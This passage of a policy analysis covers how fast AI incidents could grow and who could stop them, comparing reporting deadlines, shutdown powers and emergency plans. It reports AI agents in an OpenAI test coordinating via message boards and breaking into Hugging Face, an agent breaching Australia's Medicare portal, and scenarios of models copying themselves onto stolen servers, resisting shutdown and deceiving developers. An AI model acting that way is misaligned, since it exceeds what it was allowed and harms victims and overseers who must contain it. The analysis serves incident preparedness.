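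The quick repair of 5 and 6 July erased the old board and closed the known weakness, but agents were leaving messages again less than three days later. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that the automated guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity. OpenAI ran the test without them because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

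### Could AI harms outrun every human decision?

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that some losses of control could happen faster than people can decide what to do. His examples include groups of agents that interact too quickly for anyone to oversee. For such accidents he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange. When an AI system deliberately resists control, which is among the most serious cases, he prefers planned steps that people authorize, because an intelligent opponent adapts.

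The next table compares how long different harms would take to grow a thousandfold if nothing slowed them down.

| Case | Doubling time | Thousandfold growth | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer worm, without AI | 8.5 seconds | 85 seconds | Measured |
| Instructions among agents that check in every 30 minutes | 13 to 19 minutes | 2 to 3 hours | Calculated from *AgentWorm*'s success rates |
| OpenAI's agents joining the board, first three hours | 31 minutes | 5 hours | Measured |
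| Copies with unlimited targets | 53 minutes | 9 hours | Palisade's simulator |
| OpenAI's agents, 9 to 11 July | 18 hours | 7.5 days | Measured, with new batches |
| Copies that pay their way | 6.9 days | 10 weeks | Invented example |

The Slammer worm spread faster than people could decide how to respond in 2003, so some harms can do this without AI. The AI cases with measured or simulated times are slower. Several would still be too fast for a committee, and a response that took five and a half hours would be too late for two of them. A prepared person who could act within ten minutes would be in time for all of them, provided that a person or system detected the harm while it was still small.

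AI harms could spread faster than this, because the 30 minutes between check-ins is only a default setting. If agents contacted one another every ten seconds, the lowest success rate in *AgentWorm* would give a doubling time of about six seconds, shorter than Slammer's. This may be too fast for today's agents, since a model needs some time to read a message and act on it. But even at one contact a minute, the number of affected agents would double every 38 seconds, and all of them would receive the instruction before anyone could decide on a useful response.

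Scarce hardware limits copying much more than it limits the spread of instructions. Each new copy needs a GPU server that someone has left open, while an instruction can spread through agents that companies and individuals already pay for. Each agent that people connect to a shared network also increases the number of agents an instruction could reach.

Saturation limits both. If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, no more than about 6 percent of OpenAI's agents ever used the message board. Agents with solvable tasks had less reason to look for it. The damage can still be unacceptable, since 700 agents were enough to break into Hugging Face.

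How easily people can stop a harm depends heavily on whose computers it runs on. OpenAI's agents all used OpenAI's computers, so one company could stop them once it knew what they were doing. Stolen servers would belong to many owners, and defenders would have to find the copies on them one by one. Like isolating patients, removing copies this way works only if the average wait before removal is shorter than 1.44 doubling times, which is 76 minutes for copies that double every 53 minutes. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. If copying became as easy outside the laboratory as inside it, defenders would need either much faster detection or a measure that blocks all the copies at once.

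Defenders can use AI too. Hugging Face's staff used agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task they say would usually take days. Faster analysis shortens deliberation, which is otherwise hard to speed up without guessing. METR also needed agents to read the records in time, but the agents made mistakes that its researchers did not notice for a while. One agent at first missed a large amount of the data. A responder who has ten minutes rather than a week may have to act on the agents' first answer before anyone can catch such an error.

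## Who can stop an AI incident, and how soon

Suppose an AI company's unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud servers. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to list what a government would need to know that day: who would detect the escape, which agency would be responsible, whom it should consult, and what legal power would let anyone shut the servers down. If these questions aren't settled beforehand, officials have to settle them while the copies multiply.

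### Who can switch off what

| Who | What it can switch off | Under what power | Known or required delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own test runs, the models it hosts, its customers' access | Ownership and contracts | OpenAI took 5.5 hours to begin stopping its tests in July 2026, and ten days to finish |
| Cloud provider | Rented servers and customer accounts | Its contract with the customer, or an official order | The AI laws discussed below set none |
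| Affected company | Its own machines, connections and passwords | Ownership | At Hugging Face, the agents' last recorded action came almost 2.5 days after the first data left |
| National agency | The sale or use of a model in its territory | Statute | In the EU, seven days for "high-risk" systems |
| Other governments | Use of the model in their own territory | Their own laws | Australia waited at least two months to hear of one breach |

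While a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can stop it without asking anyone. Once copies run elsewhere, shutting down those computers won't stop them. If the copies run on a cloud provider's computers, the provider can switch them off, but they may look like an ordinary paying customer who uses a lot of processors, so somebody has to tell the provider which account to close. If the copied model is one that anyone can download, like the Qwen models in Palisade's tests, the developer cannot recall it.

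These handovers happen one after another. Suppose the developer takes five and a half hours to act, as OpenAI did, and the cloud provider then takes just as long to check that the request is genuine. If copies double every hour, one copy becomes about 2,000 in those 11 hours. If the two companies had agreed beforehand whose phone call is enough to close an account, and the provider acted within minutes, there would be about 45 copies.

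A company under attack can protect itself without knowing where the attack comes from. Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents a week before anyone connected them with OpenAI. But blocking the agents at one company does not stop them from trying another.

Governments act late in this chain because they usually depend on somebody else's report. They may also have to work out which agency is in charge. The EU has made this simpler. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments from July give the European Commission's AI Office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Since 2 August the Commission has also been able to demand information, obtain access to general-purpose models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall takes a model off the market but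 does not stop copies on stolen servers.

The United States has been slower to settle who is responsible. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) called for a clearer division of responsibility between agencies, regular drills, and a hotline staffed by people who would recognize an AI emergency. More than a year later, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, still recommended that the government choose a lead agency for AI risks.

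### Deadlines to report

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to companies that train the largest models. In the EU, the AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted by the Future of Life Institute. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets deadlines in days for these reports.

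The table converts each deadline into a number of doublings. The California rows are based on the California Legislature's statute, and the New York rows are based on the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026).

| Rule | Incident | What starts the clock | Time to report | Doublings at T = 1 hour | Doublings at T = 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | The developer discovers it | 15 days | 360 | 15 |
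| SB 53 | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers that risk | 24 hours | 24 | 1 |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | The developer determines that it has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | 72 | 3 |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers that risk | 24 hours | 24 | 1 |
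| EU AI Act | Serious incident | No stated moment | "Without undue delay" | – | – |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The company learns that its model was involved | 2 days | 48 | 2 |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | The same | 5 days | 120 | 5 |
| EU code | Other serious incidents | The same | Up to 15 days | Up to 360 | Up to 15 |

Fifteen doublings multiply a harm by almost 33,000. A harm that doubles every hour would probably run out of targets before even a 24-hour reporting deadline.

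A company can meet all these deadlines without stopping the incident. New York requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for responding to critical safety incidents, but the act leaves any time limit for stopping them to the company. If a company commits to a limit in its framework and misses it, the state could fine it up to $1 million for a first violation.

The July 2026 attack shows how late reporting deadlines start to run. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on 20 July. A 24-hour deadline from then would have ended on 21 July, New York's 72 hours on 23 July, the EU code's five days on 25 July and California's 15 days on 4 August. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, according to CNAS. That was about as fast as the strictest of these rules would require, but eight days after the attack had ended.

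It is also doubtful that either state law would have applied. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
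- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the deception rule can trigger the deadline before anyone is hurt or property is damaged. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes the harms in California's definition in nearly the same terms. The July attack caused no known injuries, and a lawyer could argue for weeks about whether the agents' behavior met the deception test. The EU code fits better because the attack was plainly a cybersecurity breach.

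A late report can still help, because an agency that learns of one attack can warn the next target. California lets its officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the list doesn't include foreign governments. California and New York both exempt the reports from their public records laws, so the public will see only anonymized annual summaries, starting in January 2027 in California and a year later in New York.

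Members of the public can also file reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This could matter more than the 15-day deadline, because the victim of an attack often notices it before the developer does, as Hugging Face did.

One EU rule gives a government a deadline to act. When somebody reports a serious incident with a high-risk AI system, such as one that manages critical infrastructure, the national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days, according to the law firm Freshfields. A harm that doubles daily grows 128-fold in that time. According to Orrick, amendments have delayed most duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, so the rules for general-purpose models matter more for now.

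### Two government cases from June 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

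Detection accounted for most of the government's delay, because at least two months passed before it knew there was anything to decide. Whether a reporting law would have helped depends on when OpenAI understood what its agent had done. If someone there knew in June, a duty to tell the affected country within 24 hours would have removed nearly all of the wait, but the duty would not have applied until September if nobody knew before then.

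*China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), published in The Strategist four months before the Medicare breach, warned that Australia planned to handle AI incidents under its existing crisis framework, which has no category for them. The closest category is a cyber incident, an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. The article's examples of incidents outside this category are a model that coaches someone in making biological weapons and one that evades its operator and copies itself. The Medicare breach, however, fits the cyber category fairly well. Australia already had a minister, a coordinating department and a response plan for cyber incidents, but the response depended on someone reporting the breach.

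The US government acted before it had a plan. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July, 19 days later.

The authorization delay was short because officials found a power in a law written for another purpose and did not have to wait for Congress. The company could carry out the order by changing its own systems. Any long delay before the withdrawal was probably in deciding whether to act. The longest interval with known dates is the 19 days it took to undo the measure.

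The order was also much less predictable than a playbook, because Anthropic could not have looked up the trigger beforehand or known when the restriction would end. We can learn little from this case about stopping an escaped model, since an order to a developer works only on the copies the developer controls.

### What the proposed plans contain

Most plans for AI emergencies agree that somebody should write down who does what. They differ in how close they come to doing it.

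*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, examines cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. It found no clear thresholds for when such a case should set off an emergency response, and no common approach to escalation among AI companies. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of these incidents and on criteria for detecting them. It also recommends that developers write escalation protocols, rehearse them regularly and prepare "rapid and flexible" containment measures. These steps would shorten deliberation and authorization, but the report does not set the threshold for an emergency response.

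In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that companies write a "national security case" before releasing a powerful model. This is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable danger. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no training in cybersecurity find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Anything that weakens a claim would count as an incident. If a user with no security training then broke into a company with the model's help, that would be an incident even if the break-in did little damage.

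Under Ortega's proposal, an AI company that discovers an incident would have to tell a government agency at once, with 24 hours as the outer limit. The agency could coordinate emergency containment. Afterwards it could examine the model to find the cause and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. Ortega takes these steps from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

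This trigger comes much earlier than the ones in the state laws. It would also produce more reports, many about small matters, so the agency would need people who can sort them quickly. A larger problem is that the proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would not cover the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an internal test. Ortega says companies could in principle write such cases for internal use as well, and the July incident is a good reason to do so.

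China has gone furthest in official planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and The Strategist calls China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. Guidelines from September 2025 define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. They divide the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

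Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) consider this only a foundation in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. They find that current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and they want developers to test for catastrophic dangers and commit in advance to safety measures at stated thresholds. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory already has "yellow lines", beyond which a model needs extra protection, and "red lines", which can stop its further development or release. Because such thresholds are based on what a model can do, they can put precautions in place before an incident but don't show when one has begun.

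### What to switch off, and in what order

Gruetzemacher's proposal describes the action itself in more detail. It separates accidents from systems that resist control and sets out three classes of severity.

| Class | Accident | System that resists control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
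| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency limits on computing | Cutting networks, denying the system computing power, coordinated action between countries |
| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production, even with catastrophic side effects |

Gruetzemacher thinks institutions could introduce circuit breakers for accidents now with little political difficulty, because operators can reset them quickly. Measures against an AI system that resists being stopped need national security authorization.

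Containment alone is not enough, because the threat can spread again if operators reconnect a network before removing it. Removal may be simple after an accident, but an AI system that resists could have left dormant copies on other devices. A shutdown against such a system could therefore last much longer than its planners expect, which would make a false alarm more disruptive.

Responders may not know at first which column an incident belongs in. METR needed tens of thousands of messages and files to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Starting with class 0 measures makes sense because isolating a test environment helps in either case. Measures in the higher classes need a diagnosis, and the proposal leaves detection and verification to others.

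Mengesha and colleagues ask what capabilities a government would need, whatever the incident. For each of four threats (loss of control, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack), they wrote scenarios that differ in three yes-or-no features. They then judged whether capabilities such as containing deployed models would apply, whether the government could use them in time, and whether anything else could replace them. They also rated each capability's effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

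In most cases they judged that the government could not use the capability in time without preparing first. Existing institutions could cover part of the need in biological attacks and cyberattacks, but much less of it in a loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute. If each of those 12 worked 95 percent of the time, and their failures were unrelated, all 12 would work at the same time in 54 percent of cases.

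Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. The order changed when only capabilities that could end the crisis outright counted. Containing deployed models came first, qualifying in 32 percent of scenarios, and mobilizing institutions fell to 4 percent. A government that mostly practices coordination may therefore do it well and still lack the means to shut a model down.

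These results come from a pilot that covered 13 of 65 capabilities. The research team assigned the ratings itself, at most two per capability. The researchers hold the ranking "lightly", and it would be unwise to base a budget on it. The finding that governments need to prepare seems more reliable, since it also fits what happened in Hawaii and at Silicon Valley Bank.

RAND looks for gaps by running exercises in which participants play senior members of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to an AI crisis. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) offers another plan for governments, which Gruetzemacher considers thorough and more specific than earlier plans.

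### Which steps could start now

Suppose responders can still contain a harm that has grown a thousandfold since the developer noticed it, which gives them about ten doubling times.

| Step | Delay it shortens | What it needs | In time at T = 1 day? | In time at T = 1 hour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A circuit breaker cuts a test off from the network | Deliberation, authorization, execution | A decision by the developer | Yes | Yes |
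| An engineer on duty may stop any test after a stated alert | Deliberation, authorization | A decision by the developer | Yes | Yes |
| Developer and cloud provider agree on how to close an account | Authorization, execution | A contract | Yes | Yes, with staff on call |
| Developers must tell a national agency within 24 hours | Detection by the government | New law in the US | Yes, with nine days left | No |
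| An agency can order cloud providers to cut off a model | Authorization | New law in many countries | Yes, if rehearsed | Only with direct alerts |
| Several countries shut systems down together | Authorization, execution | International agreements | Doubtful | No |

For a harm that doubles every hour, every measure that would work depends on companies, and they could authorize most of these measures this week. No statute prevents a developer from letting an engineer stop a test at night. OpenAI's five and a half hours would have met the ten-hour limit if its alert had come early enough.

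Governments have time to respond to the slower harm if they hear of it soon enough. A report filed at the EU code's five-day deadline would leave them five of the ten available days. New York's 72-hour deadline would leave seven, and a report filed at California's 15-day deadline would arrive five days too late.

New laws could shorten these delays. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to legislate on incident reporting and the White House to set clear roles. The most useful power seems to be the power to order cloud providers to cut off a model, because they control machines that the developer cannot reach. The Strategist says Australia's critical infrastructure law does not treat the computing behind advanced AI as a distinct source of risk, and recommends bringing the providers of that computing clearly under the law, including its emergency assistance provisions where relevant.

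Several proposals would also place people where they could learn of problems sooner. Wasil and colleagues suggest stationing government auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. An inspector might have heard about the message boards at OpenAI weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But an inspector without the power to stop a test could only have passed the information on.

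### Objections to fast shutdowns

Fast triggers produce false alarms, which AI companies would have to pay for. By the rule p > K/(K + H), this is a weak objection to small measures and a strong one to large measures. If stopping a test for a day costs $50,000 and could avert $5 million in harm, stopping it is justified when the probability of harm is above about 1 percent. If splitting up a national network costs $2 billion, acting on a 10 percent probability makes sense only if it would avert more than $18 billion in harm. No automatic system should split up a national network because of a single alert.

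Shutdowns can also hurt people directly. Hospitals, payment systems and power grids may come to rely on the model an official wants to switch off. Gruetzemacher warns that a loss of power could endanger people on life support and that the loss of digital infrastructure could break supply chains. He proposes preparing society for a shutdown with backup power and more secure supplies of food and medicine. Leaders would probably be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew society could survive it. These preparations are expensive and take years, but most of them would also help in an ordinary blackout.

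The Strategist lists precautions that do less damage than switching a model off, such as restricting access to it, changing its settings or rolling a service back to an earlier state. A hospital could also test each year whether it can work for a day without its AI systems.

A harder objection to answer is that a government able to switch off any model within an hour can use that power against a company it dislikes or a service its critics depend on. Mengesha and colleagues count the concentration of power among the four most severe threats from AI, so an emergency law could worsen that threat while guarding against another. For this reason, one of their rules for setting priorities allows only capabilities that require money and effort from the state but put nobody else at risk.

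CNAS argues that AI companies lack both the national security expertise and the commercial incentives to manage these risks for the public. If the companies decide when to shut down a system, a company racing its competitors has a reason to call an alert a false alarm.

Companies could reasonably hold the powers that are fast, narrow and easy to reverse, with a duty to use them once a trigger is met. Governments could hold the powers that affect many people, with orders that expire after a few days unless a court or legislature extends them. The June export order is a warning about emergency action without such limits. It was lawful, but it had no published trigger or end date, and according to Lawfare's analysis, a licensing system has emerged in practice even though the president's order disclaims one.

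### Slowing development to gain time

Governments could slow the arrival of new dangers instead of making institutions faster. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions the best-known recent call for this, by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He asked for "pacing the frontier", with independent evaluators inside the leading laboratories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He wants governments to be able to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

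The wait would give evaluators and responders more time to prepare for each new model, but it would not change the doubling time of an incident that has already begun. If a company now moves to a much stronger model every six months, adding the wait would lengthen that interval by a third to a half. In 60 days, a company could write a stopping rule, rehearse it and correct what went wrong.

A legislature could do much less. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it, and New York's act will have taken more than a year to take effect after signing. These figures exclude the time spent writing and debating the bills. If stopping an incident requires a new power over cloud providers, that power would probably not exist by the end of a 90-day wait.

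Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules in their own favor. The charge has some force, since a company that already has a very strong model loses less by waiting than one trying to catch up. It would have less force if the wait applied only above a high level of capability and outsiders decided when it ended. Companies that coordinate without a law also risk being sued. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic and three other companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

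Gruetzemacher doubts that slowing AI development is politically feasible, and argues that governments can start on resilience immediately because it does not require anyone to stop building AI. CNAS similarly wants the government to prepare without burdensome rules that would make the United States lose its lead. Slowing down and preparing are compatible, and preparation is more useful if governments have time to finish it.

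Institutions can also easily waste the time they have to respond. OpenAI had about six weeks between when its staff first saw a message board and the attack on Hugging Face.
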